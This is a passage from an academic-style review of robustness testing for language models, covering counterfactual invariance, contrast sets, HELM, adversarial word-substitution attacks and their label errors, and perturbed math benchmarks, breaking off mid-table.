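Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a definition that ties robustness to a particular kind of change. Let Z be something that shouldn't influence the prediction, such as the film's genre. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had been the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

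f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

with exceptions only in cases of probability zero. The genre classifier is invariant to spelling but not to genre.

The choice of Z depends on the task. In one of Veitch and colleagues' examples, a model predicts how many people will find a product review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" shouldn't alter its prediction, but in sentiment analysis the same edit would change the label.

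In practice, nobody can observe the review that the same person would have written about a western instead of a horror film. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance nevertheless has consequences that researchers can check in unedited data. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion determines what they write, then an invariant model must satisfy

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

This means that among texts with the same gold label Y, the model's predictions are statistically independent of Z. The genre classifier violates this condition because, of the 500 positive reviews, it labels all 450 reviews of westerns positive and none of the 50 reviews of horror films. Detecting the violation requires a record of each film's genre, but it doesn't require editing any reviews.

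The condition can be different if the text causes the label, as when people read a review and then vote on whether it helped. Suppose that a common cause links Z to the label, and that the way people collected the data didn't select for particular combinations of the two. An invariant model must then satisfy

f(X) ⊥ Z

so its predictions must be independent of Z over all the texts together. It would be a mistake to demand this of the film reviews. A perfect sentiment classifier would label 90% of the westerns and 10% of the horror films positive, because that is how many are positive, and it would fail. If the link comes only from selection, and is "purely spurious", the condition is again the one that compares texts with the same label. Roughly, a link is purely spurious if, once Z is known, the parts of the text that Z doesn't affect contain all the text's information about the label.

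Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A model that meets them could still change its answer on individual reviews when the genre changes, so editing the genre in a review is the more direct test.

Invariance also has a proven benefit on new data where the causal structure and the share of each label stay the same and only the non-causal link between genre and sentiment differs. If the label causes the text, the invariant model with the lowest expected error on the training data, measured by squared error or cross-entropy, also has the lowest expected error of all invariant models on the new data. If the text causes the label, the same result requires the link to be purely spurious. It also requires either that genre and sentiment have no common cause, or that there is no selection and the common cause simply adds to the text's effect on the label.

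The theorem only compares invariant models with each other. The best invariant model may do worse on the training data than a model that uses the genre. It also isn't guaranteed to have the best worst-case performance on new datasets, unless the link is purely spurious and no value of Z completely determines the label.

In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether Amazon reviews were helpful. They arranged the training data so that the star rating matched the label (high for "helpful", low for "unhelpful") in only 30% of cases. Ordinary BERT learned this pattern and did worse than guessing on test data where the figure was 80%. Versions penalised during training for violating the appropriate condition did better on such data, but somewhat worse on data like the training set. On a task where the label caused the text, penalising violations of the wrong condition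 made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in most language tasks the label does depend on the features that researchers call spurious. For example, the word "not" in a hypothesis is a well-known sign of contradiction in SNLI, but deleting it usually changes whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. A model that ignored "not" would make many errors, so testing for invariance is the wrong way to find out whether a model relies on the word too much.

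### Can single words be innocent?

In their 2021 work on competency problems, Gardner and colleagues begin from a much stronger requirement. They call a task with two labels a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label:

p(y | xᵢ) = 1/2 for every feature xᵢ

Their rule that edits should change the label about half the time comes from a formal result. Let rᵢ be the bias in how people wrote the original examples, as before. Let sᵢ be the probability that an edit changes the label, given that the edited example contains feature i. Let eᵢ be the probability that an edit adds the feature where it was missing or removes it where it was present. In the edited examples, feature i gives no information about the label if and only if

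rᵢ = 0, or sᵢ = 1/2, or eᵢ = 1

If rᵢ = 0, there was no bias to remove. If eᵢ = 1 for every feature, an editor would have to add every missing word to every text, which is impossible. The remaining option is to change half the labels. The proof assumes that features occur independently of each other, and that the chance of changing a feature is independent of the chance of changing the label. Real editing violates this, since someone reversing a review's sentiment is far more likely to change "best" than "horror", so Gardner and colleagues treat the result as a guideline.

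The genre example shows what the rule means for a test. If editors reverse a randomly chosen share s of the reviews and always keep the genre, the accuracy of the genre classifier on the edited reviews is

0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.9 − 0.8s

A meaning-preserving test leaves every review's sentiment unchanged (s = 0), so the edited set keeps the whole link between genre and sentiment, and the classifier scores 90%. If the editors reverse the sentiment of every review, the classifier scores 10%. If they reverse half, the link disappears and the classifier scores 50%, the same as guessing.

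Gardner and colleagues also offer an informal explanation of why training might make models under-sensitive. A training set hardly ever contains two texts that differ in a single word, so it provides little evidence about which small changes alter the label, and many functions fit the data. If the learning method tends to produce simple functions, and simple functions tend to change their output less often, the model's output will probably stay the same after some edits that change the correct label. Locally edited examples provide evidence about which edits do so.

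Models pick up weak links between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues took ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after it had been trained on SNLI, and gave it single words as input. For each label, they used a statistical test to find the 50 words most strongly linked to it and the 50 least linked. The model's average probability for the label was higher on the strongly linked words than on the least linked ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. A single word is a very unnatural input, as they point out, and the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

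Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that not every such link is a fault. He invents a tiny language in which every sentence names a food, then says that it was or wasn't something, then gives an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". If people who write about pizza mostly like it, then "pizza" has a link to positive sentiment that is spurious by any definition, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would leave the sentiment unchanged.

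"Delicious" is a different matter. Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences without a negation, and β₋ the share of negative sentences without one. Positive adjectives then appear in a share β₊ of the positive sentences and 1 − β₋ of the negative ones, where "wasn't" reverses them. "Was" appears in shares of β₊ and β₋. For neither the adjective nor the verb to give anything away, both of these must hold:

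β₊ = 1 − β₋ and β₊ = β₋

So β₊ and β₋ must both be one half, which means people would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". People don't write this way, and the imbalance isn't a bias in the ordinary sense. Even if they did, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would still reverse a sentence's sentiment. A word can therefore be a cause of the label without being statistically linked to it.

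Eisenstein concludes that a statistical link is necessary for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, but doesn't prove that it is. Deciding that takes knowledge of the task. This seems right for choosing what to test, because a tester who treated every correlated word as an artifact would have to include "delicious" and would end up with a list too long to be useful.

### Questions that a model should stop answering

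Welbl and colleagues built an automatic search for under-sensitivity. It does the opposite of TextFooler, looking for changes in meaning that the model ignores. They used SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the passage doesn't answer some of the questions, so models learn to respond "no answer" to those.

The program takes a question that the model has answered and replaces a name with another of the same type, or a word with another of the same part of speech. "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?" The passage is very unlikely to answer the new question, so "no answer" should now be correct. Welbl and colleagues count the search as successful only if the model repeats its original answer with a higher probability than before:

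P(original answer | altered question) > P(original answer | original question)

In one passage, the Spanish capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. BERT was 98% confident in "San Mateo" when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to. It was 99% confident in the same answer when asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to.

Swapping names succeeded on 34% of the questions with one replacement and 32 random candidates, and on 54.7% with up to six replacements and 256 candidates at each step. Swapping other words succeeded on up to 95%. When the researchers inspected successful edits, they judged 84% of the name swaps to be valid questions that needed a new answer, but only 51% of the other swaps. Most of the rest were ungrammatical or incoherent, or had the same answer as before. Adjusting for this brings both success rates to somewhat under 50%, so most of the apparent gap between them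 comes from faulty edits.

These rates come from a search, so they measure the worst case and don't mean that BERT ignores half of all changed names. The failure is still striking because SQuAD2.0 includes over 43,000 unanswerable questions that people wrote to teach models when not to answer. RoBERTa's rate was lower, at 34.5%.

Welbl and colleagues then added randomly altered questions, labelled "no answer", to BERT's training data. The success rate of the larger search fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, and overall F1 stayed at 76.5. But F1 on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while accuracy on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0% to 80.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model predicting "no answer" more often in general, rather than from closer reading.

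Another of their experiments connects under-sensitivity to a known shortcut. They trained a smaller BERT on passages that each contained only one person, one date or one number, depending on the question. A model can answer "How many...?" in such a passage by finding the only number and ignoring the rest of the question. The test passages contained several candidates. Adding altered questions to the training data raised F1 by 3.5 points for people, 7.4 for dates and 10.9 for numbers. The scores were still 11 to 22 points below those of a model trained on passages without the one-candidate restriction. This is better evidence of reliance on a spurious feature than the search results alone, because the researchers knew what the shortcut was and saw the scores rise when they made the shortcut less useful.

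### The trade-off between the two errors

Training a model to ignore small edits could make it ignore edits that matter. Researchers first raised this problem for image classifiers. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied models that provably gave the same answer after any sufficiently small change to an image. They found changes within that limit that altered what people saw in the image. Because the models' answers couldn't change, they were wrong for the altered images.

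The cause is a measure of distance that doesn't match meaning. Let x be the original, x₁ an edited version with the same correct label, and x₂ an edited version with a different one. The problem arises when

distance(x, x₁) > distance(x, x₂)

A model that is stable over a region large enough to include x₁ will then give x₂ the same answer as x, so one of those two answers must be wrong. This happens often in text. Rewording a review can change most of its words but keep its sentiment, while changing the single word "best" to "worst" reverses it.

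Tramèr and colleagues also prove that overly stable classifiers can arise because standard datasets contain predictive features that are too robust. A film's genre is such a feature in the imaginary reviews. It predicts the sentiment in 90% of them, and small changes of wording rarely change it, so training that rewards both accuracy and stability favors a model that uses it.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) looked for the trade-off in language models. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. One training method, SAFER, randomly replaces words with rough synonyms, chosen from their near neighbours in an embedding. Another, A2T, trains on edits that a search has found to be harmful. The researchers then attacked each trained model with synonyms and with antonyms. The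 synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the model's answer changed. The antonym attack could replace only one word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same.

The table gives the two attack success rates in per cent, with synonyms first and antonyms second. Lower is better for both.

| Model and task | Normal training | A2T | SAFER | Balanced training |
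|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiNLI | 36.6 / 57.5 | 21.7 / 56.5 | 10.6 / 63.3 | 25.7 / 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 30.9 / 55.9 | 19.8 / 56.8 | 10.0 / 67.2 | 27.5 / 33.0 |
| BERT, Quora | 21.2 / 44.9 | 14.7 / 36.3 | 4.8 / 50.1 | 15.7 / 16.2 |
| RoBERTa, Quora | 18.9 / 40.5 | 13.0 / 42.4 | 4.9 / 46.1 | 16.9 / 13.0 |

SAFER greatly reduced over-sensitivity but increased under-sensitivity in all four cases, by 5 to 11 points. BERT's ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 83.8%. A developer who tracked only accuracy and synonym attacks would have considered SAFER a clear success.

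The results for A2T are less consistent. Antonym attacks became slightly more successful against RoBERTa but less successful against BERT, where their success rate fell by almost nine points on the Quora questions. These figures seem to come from single training runs. When the edit added or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, SAFER produced a trade-off on the Quora questions but no significant one on MultiNLI. Training against over-sensitivity can therefore increase under-sensitivity, depending on the training method and the edit.

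The balanced method, in the last column, trains a model to represent a text and its synonym version similarly, and a text and its antonym version differently. Both success rates were lower than with normal training, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. However, the synonym rates are well above SAFER's. The training antonyms also came from the same source as the test antonyms, so the model may partly have learned that a swapped antonym matters, whether or not it changes the meaning.

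Chen and colleagues acknowledge that not every antonym changes the label. If "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" becomes "the weather is bad, we should go out and have fun", the speaker is still recommending outdoor activities. Chen and colleagues left out examples where an antonym was unlikely to change the answer, such as neutral sentence pairs. Wrong labels would inflate the antonym rates in every column, so the comparison between training methods is more reliable than the rates themselves.

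Training on edits that change the correct answer seems to do less harm than training on edits that preserve it. When Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on altered questions, its F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3 on a set of Jia and Liang's passages, which contain distracting sentences that leave the correct answer unchanged. Attention to the details of the question apparently helped with both kinds of edit.

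BERT and RoBERTa are far weaker than current chat models and were trained very differently, so these effects may not be the same size in current models. But the mismatch between distance and meaning is a property of language, so it would affect any model trained to be stable over a region defined by distance.

### The case against defining robustness as stability

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers took the usual definition of robustness from computer vision and that it suits language badly. By this definition, a model is robust at a text x if

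f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ within distance ε of x

where x and x′ are lists of word embeddings. Almost all the points in this region correspond to no words at all. A harmless-looking region may contain one such point that changes the prediction, and the model then fails the check although no one could ever type the input.

Even if the definition covers only points that correspond to words, it allows little more than replacing one word with another. A model could be robust around "the movie was good", and so handle "the film was nice", but still be unable to classify "an enjoyable thriller". Embeddings also often place "good" close to "bad", because people use the two words in similar contexts. Requiring the model's output to stay the same around "good" can therefore require the model to ignore the difference between them.

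They propose to define robustness by a linguistic rule instead of a distance. A rule might negate a sentence, for example, and turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", with a new label. If p is the model's performance before the rule and p′ its performance on the texts that the rule generates, the model is robust to the rule when

average of p′ ≥ p − τ

for some small tolerance τ. The definition asks for correct answers and not for unchanged ones, so it covers label-changing edits as well as meaning-preserving ones. It doesn't determine which rules matter, so someone still has to choose them.

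Researchers trained small networks on short film reviews to see whether the usual kind of robustness helps with negation, mixed opinions and sarcasm. They trained some of the networks with a method that keeps predictions stable within a distance ε of the input. This stability training didn't reliably teach the networks to handle any of the three. On mixed opinions in the researchers' own test sentences, the simplest networks' accuracy fell from 47% to 29%. On negation, another type's accuracy rose from 38% to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. But the networks had only about 40,000 adjustable parameters and mostly did no better than guessing even without stability training, so they had little ability to lose.

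Without any stability training, BERT scored 79% on the negated sentences, 70% on mixed opinions and about 85% on sarcasm. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90%, no higher than that of the small networks. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect the difference comes mainly from the huge amount of text BERT was pretrained on.

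## What the methods find on the same models

The classifier that reads only a film's genre is a hypothetical model that passes one kind of test and fails the other. To learn how often real models do this, researchers have to run both kinds of test on the same models. If the results usually agreed, a developer could use automatic edits, which take less work, instead of contrast sets.

### Typos and contrast sets in HELM

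*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 language models on 16 main tasks. Its benchmark, HELM, gives every model the same prompts, usually with five worked examples, and reports robustness alongside accuracy. The models are now old; the most accurate, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, predates ChatGPT.

HELM divides robustness into invariance and equivariance. A model is invariant if its answer stays the same when an edit preserves the meaning, and equivariant if its answer changes correctly when an edit alters the meaning. Over-sensitivity is a failure of invariance, and under-sensitivity is a failure of equivariance.

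To test invariance, a program puts the text in lower case, contracts phrases such as "it is", and replaces each space with one to three spaces. It also tries to misspell each word with a probability of 10%, using a list of common misspellings. The horror-film review might come out as "a slow, beatiful horror film, and the best thing i saw this year", with uneven gaps between the words. Liang and colleagues kept the edits mild to imitate what users type. They applied the edits to 14 of the 16 tasks, leaving out the two summarisation tasks because it is hard to specify how an edit should affect the correct output there.

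They had no general way to make label-changing edits and determine the new answers, so they tested equivariance with the existing contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, which covered only two of the tasks, BoolQ and IMDb. They dropped the BoolQ edits that don't change the answer.

Both kinds of robustness use the same formula:

robustness = average over all questions of (lowest score on any version of the question)

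The original question always counts as one of the versions, so robustness can't exceed accuracy. When answers are scored as either right or wrong, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers every version correctly. On the contrast sets, this score is the same as contrast consistency.

In question answering, the models typically lost 5 to 10 points to the mild edits. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because when Liang and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on the median task varied by less than three points for 24 of 28 models. Romanou and colleagues found that adding more edits of one type lowers performance further.

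Accuracy and robustness were very strongly correlated on every task. It would be easy to conclude that accurate models are robust and need no separate test. Liang and colleagues warn that the correlation may partly reflect how they measured robustness, and some simple algebra supports them. Let a be a model's accuracy and d the share of its correct answers that it loses after the edits. Then

robustness = a × (1 − d)

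If every model loses 10% of its correct answers, models with accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80% have robustness scores of 36%, 54% and 72%. Accuracy and robustness are then perfectly correlated, and they would still be if every model lost half of its correct answers. The reported correlation therefore shows that the models lost similar shares, but those shares could be large. It also mostly concerns typos and spacing, because 12 of the 14 tasks had no contrast set.

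One of the exceptions was TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. It was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but the mild edits cut its score from 72.6% to 38.9%.

HELM's invariance score also keeps the prompt format fixed, so it doesn't measure the effect of harmless format changes, which can matter far more than typos. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues varied the instructions and labels around a question. With one format, an early Anthropic model scored 67.3% on a question-answering task. The same format reduced the score of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, from about 60% to 8.5%.

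All the models did much worse on the BoolQ contrast sets. Liang and colleagues describe a cluster of models with moderate accuracy and very low robustness. One of them, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, got 55% of the original questions right but got every version of a question right only 3.6% of the time.

On yes-or-no questions, 55% is close to chance. A model that gave every version of a question the same answer would have a robustness of zero. A model that guessed at random would have a robustness of 25% on sets with one edited question and 12.5% on sets with two. GPT-J's result looks more like repeating an answer than guessing, although guessing would also produce a low score on larger sets. Either way, the contrast sets showed that the model could hardly do the task, whereas a loss of 5 to 10 points from typos would have made it look weak but fairly stable.

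### Several tests on fine-tuned models

HELM gives models a few examples in the prompt. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) mostly tested models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further on a task's own data. They fine-tuned 19 models from five families, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and also tested a few models with prompts alone. They describe HELM's robustness tests as using only small edits that preserve meaning, which is true of most HELM tasks but overlooks the contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb.

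The table shows some of their results. Each row gives the best score by a model that got at least 85% on its ordinary test, and how many points lower that was than the model's ordinary score. Scores are accuracy in per cent, or F1 for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The crowd revisions come from Kaushik and colleagues.

| Test | What the edit or test changes | Best score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
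| SQuAD, paraphrased questions | Wording only | 92.6 | 1.4 |
| SQuAD, questions paraphrased to mislead | Wording only | 85.9 | 8.1 |
| SQuAD, distracting sentence added | The passage but not the answer | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| IMDb, expert contrast set | The sentiment | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| SNLI, crowd revisions | The label | 82.9 | 9.2 |
| BoolQ, expert contrast set | Often the answer | 79.3 | 9.9 |
| Quora, question pairs with scrambled words | Often whether the questions match | 50.9 | 42.2 |

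The type of edit is a poor guide to how much a model's performance drops. Ordinary paraphrases of SQuAD questions caused almost no drop, but misleading paraphrases caused nearly as large a drop as the BoolQ contrast set. The best model had hardly any trouble with the IMDb contrast set, even though it changes the sentiment of every review. This fits the earlier argument that an edit exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on the edited text, as can happen when a distracting sentence is added.

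The last row is the clearest case. A model can often spot duplicate questions by counting the words they share, but this fails on pairs such as "flights from London to Paris" and "flights from Paris to London", which have the same words. The best model got barely half of such pairs right, although every fine-tuned model scored over 89% on the ordinary Quora test.

Each row reports only the best result, so different rows may describe different models, and a typical model did worse. The table is therefore better evidence that a problem remains than that it has been solved. But IMDb does look nearly solved. The best model scored 95.7%, slightly higher than Gardner and colleagues scored on a sample of the edited reviews, so there is little room for improvement, and some of the remaining errors may come from faulty labels.

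BoolQ's contrast set is harder than the one for reviews. The best model scored 9.9 points lower on it than on the ordinary test set, while the 2020 model scored 15 points lower. One likely reason BoolQ is harder is that an edit may change a single word, while an edit to a review usually has to change several statements of opinion.

Better training data may make models more robust. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, on WANLI, an NLI dataset that they consider higher in quality than SNLI or MultiNLI. The model handled the crowd revisions of SNLI and the "hard" examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. But it scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test set, and a low starting score makes a drop easier to avoid, which weakens this evidence.

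### High accuracy and missing skills

For the Quora task, Gupta and colleagues also used 53 CheckList tests. One ability CheckList covers is symmetry. If one question duplicates another, the second also duplicates the first, so swapping them shouldn't affect the prediction.

All 19 models had similar accuracy on the ordinary test, but their CheckList scores were much lower and varied widely. Meta's smallest OPT model scored 51% on CheckList. Every model scored below 95% on more than half of the individual tests, and below 60% on 15% to 35% of them, depending on the model.

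In HELM, accuracy differed greatly between models and robustness correlated with it. But these models have nearly the same accuracy, so it can't predict which of them will handle a negation or a change of names. A developer choosing between two Quora models with 90% accuracy would learn much more from their CheckList scores.

Larger models generally did better, but scores levelled off before they became good. On several tests, moving up one size within a family lowered accuracy by 10 points. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, did no better than T5-11B.

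All 19 models scored 60% or lower on the same seven tests, which cover five abilities. Because the models differ so much in design, their shared training data is a plausible cause. The tests may also be partly at fault, for example if they define duplicates differently than Quora does.

### Accuracy without consistency

For contrast sets, Gupta and colleagues mainly used Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions. They prompted it with an instruction and eight examples instead of fine-tuning it for each task. Its training had already included the training data for all but one of the datasets.

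Flan-T5's consistency was much lower than its accuracy on the original questions. It was far more consistent than the 2020 models on IMDb, ROPES, QUOREF and MC-TACO (a dataset about the timing of events), but its consistency was still low except on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, it answered more of the original questions correctly than the 2020 models did, without a matching gain in consistency, so a developer who looked only at the original questions would have overestimated the progress.

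Tülu 2 was almost as accurate as Flan-T5 on BoolQ and ROPES but less consistent on both. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ in consistency even when the questions, edits and scoring are the same. The cause is unclear from this comparison. Flan-T5's training included these datasets and may have taught it how to handle their questions, or Tülu 2 may rely more on shortcuts.

Written reasoning rarely made the models more consistent, though Gupta and colleagues had expected it to help. They asked Flan-T5 to explain its reasoning before answering, and one of the researchers wrote explanations for the examples in the prompt. This didn't raise consistency on any dataset. Having the model produce several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer helped only on MC-TACO and on MATRES, a dataset about the order of events. Neither technique helped Tülu 2.

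These results may not apply to current models, because Flan-T5 is small and produces short explanations, while many recent models have had extensive training in reasoning. But reasoning doesn't reliably fix the opposite fault either, which is oversensitivity to edits that shouldn't change the answer. In *Brittlebench*, reasoning only slightly reduced the harm that typos and similar edits did to Claude Opus 4.5's performance.

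### How many attacks are real?

Automatic searches seem to find far more failures than any other method. An attack success rate above 90% suggests that almost every correct answer depends on the exact wording. Gupta and colleagues checked whether the successes were genuine.

They ran five attacks on the 19 models, using 100 examples from MultiNLI and 100 from AG News, the news-sorting dataset. Besides TextFooler, they used PWWS, which also replaces words with synonyms, and BAE, which replaces or adds words that BERT predicts. DeepWordBug changes characters, and TextBugger changes characters and words.

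Their stricter version of the attack success rate counts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

- the model answers wrongly
- the true label is the same as before
- a detector classifies the edited text as genuine

The stricter rate is then

strict success rate = (correctly answered examples whose edits meet all three conditions) / (correctly answered examples)

The detector is a BERT model that the researchers trained on ordinary examples and on TextFooler's edits of them. A detector that flagged everything would bring the strict rate to zero, so they also tested theirs on unedited text. It flagged 6.6% of the unedited examples from MultiNLI and 0.8% of those from AG News, which is low enough for the system to be usable.

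Success rates fell steeply under the strict count. On MultiNLI, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, fell from 94.9% by the usual count to 6%. DeepWordBug had the smallest drop of the five attacks on that dataset, at 51.5 points, and its rate fell by 20.3 points on AG News.

The effects of the second and third conditions are worth separating because their implications are very different. If an edit changes the true label, the model may have been right to change its answer, in which case the supposed failure is an error in the test. If the detector catches an edit, the model has still failed, and the detector only prevents the failure from causing harm.

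On MultiNLI, TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger each changed the true label of about 40% of examples, averaged over the 19 models. BAE changed more and DeepWordBug fewer. If GPT2-XL was typical, excluding the examples whose true label changed would reduce TextFooler's success rate from 94.9% to roughly 55%. The detector would then have to catch about nine in ten of the remaining edits to bring the rate down to 6%. It may well have done so, since it was trained on TextFooler's edits.

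By this rough calculation, label errors explain about 40 points of the fall and the detector nearly 50. This split depends on the order of the steps. If the detector catches label-changing edits equally well, it alone would reduce the rate to about 10%. On AG News, label changes matter less, at 11% to 32%, and the detector caught over three-quarters of the valid attacks of every type except BAE.

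For judging the model itself, 55% is therefore a better estimate than 6%, which describes a model with a guard that has already seen this type of attack. An attacker who knew about the guard could also search for edits that get past it, but none of these five attacks included such a search. Even the corrected figure is high, so GPT2-XL was over-sensitive, though much less than the usual count suggests.

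The estimate is uncertain because the true labels came from GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues estimated its error rate at 10 to 20% after one of them labelled a sample of the edits by hand. Such errors tend to inflate the number of apparent label changes. If they were random, a measured rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 29 to 35%. The AG News figures are more reliable, because GPT-4's labels there matched the hand labels on at least 95% of the edits that the annotator could label.

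The person who labelled the sample by hand couldn't assign any label to 35% of TextFooler's MultiNLI edits, because they made no sense or fitted two labels equally well. The share was 17% for DeepWordBug's misspellings. GPT-4's labels don't show this problem. At least a third of TextFooler's edits in that sample were therefore unfit for testing a model, whatever the true rate of label changes.

TextFooler's edited examples were less reliably labeled than many whose labels were changed on purpose, such as those from *Break, Perturb, Build*, of which crowd workers accepted 85 to 90%. This is probably because TextFooler searches for edits that change the model's answer, and one way to change a good model's answer is to change the meaning of the text. A perfect model would change its answer only when the correct answer changed, so every successful attack on it would be an error in the test. As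 models improve, false successes should therefore make up a growing share of successful attacks unless researchers check the labels.

Random edits avoid this problem because they aren't chosen for making the model fail. HELM's misspellings may damage a sentence, but they do so whether or not the model gets the answer right.

### Newer tests and the EU AI Act

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of test to interpret the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those in education or critical infrastructure, to be robust, but it doesn't specify how to measure robustness. COMPL-AI turns the Act's broad requirements into benchmarks that developers can run. It is unofficial, and its results have no legal force.

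To test robustness, COMPL-AI measures how misspellings, changes of dialect and paraphrases affect scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It also uses BoolQ and the IMDb contrast set to test whether a model responds to small but important changes. Other benchmarks check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models and found that the smaller ones generally did badly on robustness and safety.

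Including both kinds of edit is a sensible reading of the Act. It calls for systems that are "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", which most naturally describes typos, but a model that ignored the word "not" could be very resilient in this sense and still give dangerous answers. The contrast sets are a weak part of the test, though. The best fine-tuned models had already nearly solved the one for IMDb, and the edits have been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen them in training. Liang and colleagues had the same worry about HELM, because they knew little about the training data of most of the models they tested.

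Several recent studies use only one kind of edit. Lin tested models on label-changing edits, while *Brittlebench* has only meaning-preserving ones. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) also used only meaning-preserving edits, testing 23 models with changes to vocabulary and sentence structure. Replacing words with synonyms changed Mistral Large's MMLU score, originally 80.0%, by 9.4 points, while restructuring the sentences changed it by 2.0. This comparison is useful, but it can't show whether the model would respond correctly to an edit that changed the answer.

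Researchers have become more careful about whether an edit changes the correct label. Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving only if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and keeps all the information needed to reach it. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) offers 68 automatic edits, which a researcher applies one at a time. Tran also measures how well each edit preserves meaning instead of assuming that it does, and the audit of TextFooler shows why this check is important.

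### Which test finds which failure

The table shows these results with those of the earlier experiments. The last column lists tests that can easily miss the failure.

| Failure | Test that can find it | Test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes after typos or odd spacing | Random automatic edits | Contrast sets, because human editors usually spell correctly |
| The answer depends on the phrasing or format of the prompt | Paraphrases and changes of format | Any test with one fixed prompt |
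| An unusual wording causes an error | Automatic search, with a check of the labels | Random edits |
| The model relies on a feature that the tester suspects, such as genre | An edit to that feature alone, as in a CheckList invariance test | Typos and synonyms |
| The model relies on a feature that nobody has thought of | Contrast sets | Automatic edits that leave the feature in place |
| The model ignores a detail that changes the answer, such as "almost" | Label-changing edits by people or programs | Meaning-preserving edits |
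| The model matches words instead of reading closely | Distracting sentences and scrambled word order | Ordinary paraphrases |
| The model lacks a basic skill, such as handling negation | CheckList's minimum functionality tests | Accuracy on the ordinary test set |

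## Answer-changing edits in mathematics and refusal tests of language models

In sentiment analysis and natural language inference, a model picks one of two or three labels. People now use language models mostly for longer work, such as solving a problem step by step or answering an open request. Researchers who test robustness on such work still have to choose between edits that keep the correct response the same and edits that change it. In mathematics, an edit that changes the answer can also change the method of solution or leave it intact.

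### Templates that change the numbers

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is the usual source for edits that change only the answer. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The question is how much profit he made. The value rises by 1.5 × $80,000, or $120,000, so his profit after paying for the repairs is $70,000. The same calculation works for other prices and repair bills:

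profit = 1.5 × price − repairs

A program can put in a price of $90,000 and repairs of $60,000, and compute the new answer of $75,000 without understanding the problem.

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues used templates of this kind to build GSM-Symbolic, which varies the numbers and names in GSM8K problems. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025), models did better on some versions of a problem than on others, although all the versions had the same solution. Functional-MATH, another template-based test from 2024, uses harder problems. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites relative performance drops of 58% to 80% on it for models no better than GPT-4. When Huang and colleagues made similar changes and tested models from late 2024, they found no drops of that size among the stronger ones.

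### Changing the method as well

Huang and colleagues also tested whether models keep using a familiar method when it no longer works. They took problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote a simple edit and a hard edit of each problem, changing as little of the text as they could. Both edits change the answer. The original method still works after the simple edit, which usually changes only numbers, but fails after the hard edit. To make a hard edit, an annotator might raise the degree of a polynomial, make a number too large for checking every case, or remove a symmetry that the original solution depends on.

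A second annotator checked every answer. The researchers also reviewed every problem where o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length, disagreed with the annotators, and confirmed the annotators were right. They kept 279 problems, each with an original version, a simple edit and a hard edit. The hard edits are almost as close to the originals in wording as the simple ones. When a program ranked the 279 originals by similarity to each edited problem, it scored 0.995 for the simple edits and 0.986 for the hard ones, where 1 means the right original always came first.

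The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the 18 models, all from 2024. The models reasoned step by step but weren't allowed to run code, because a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possibility.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
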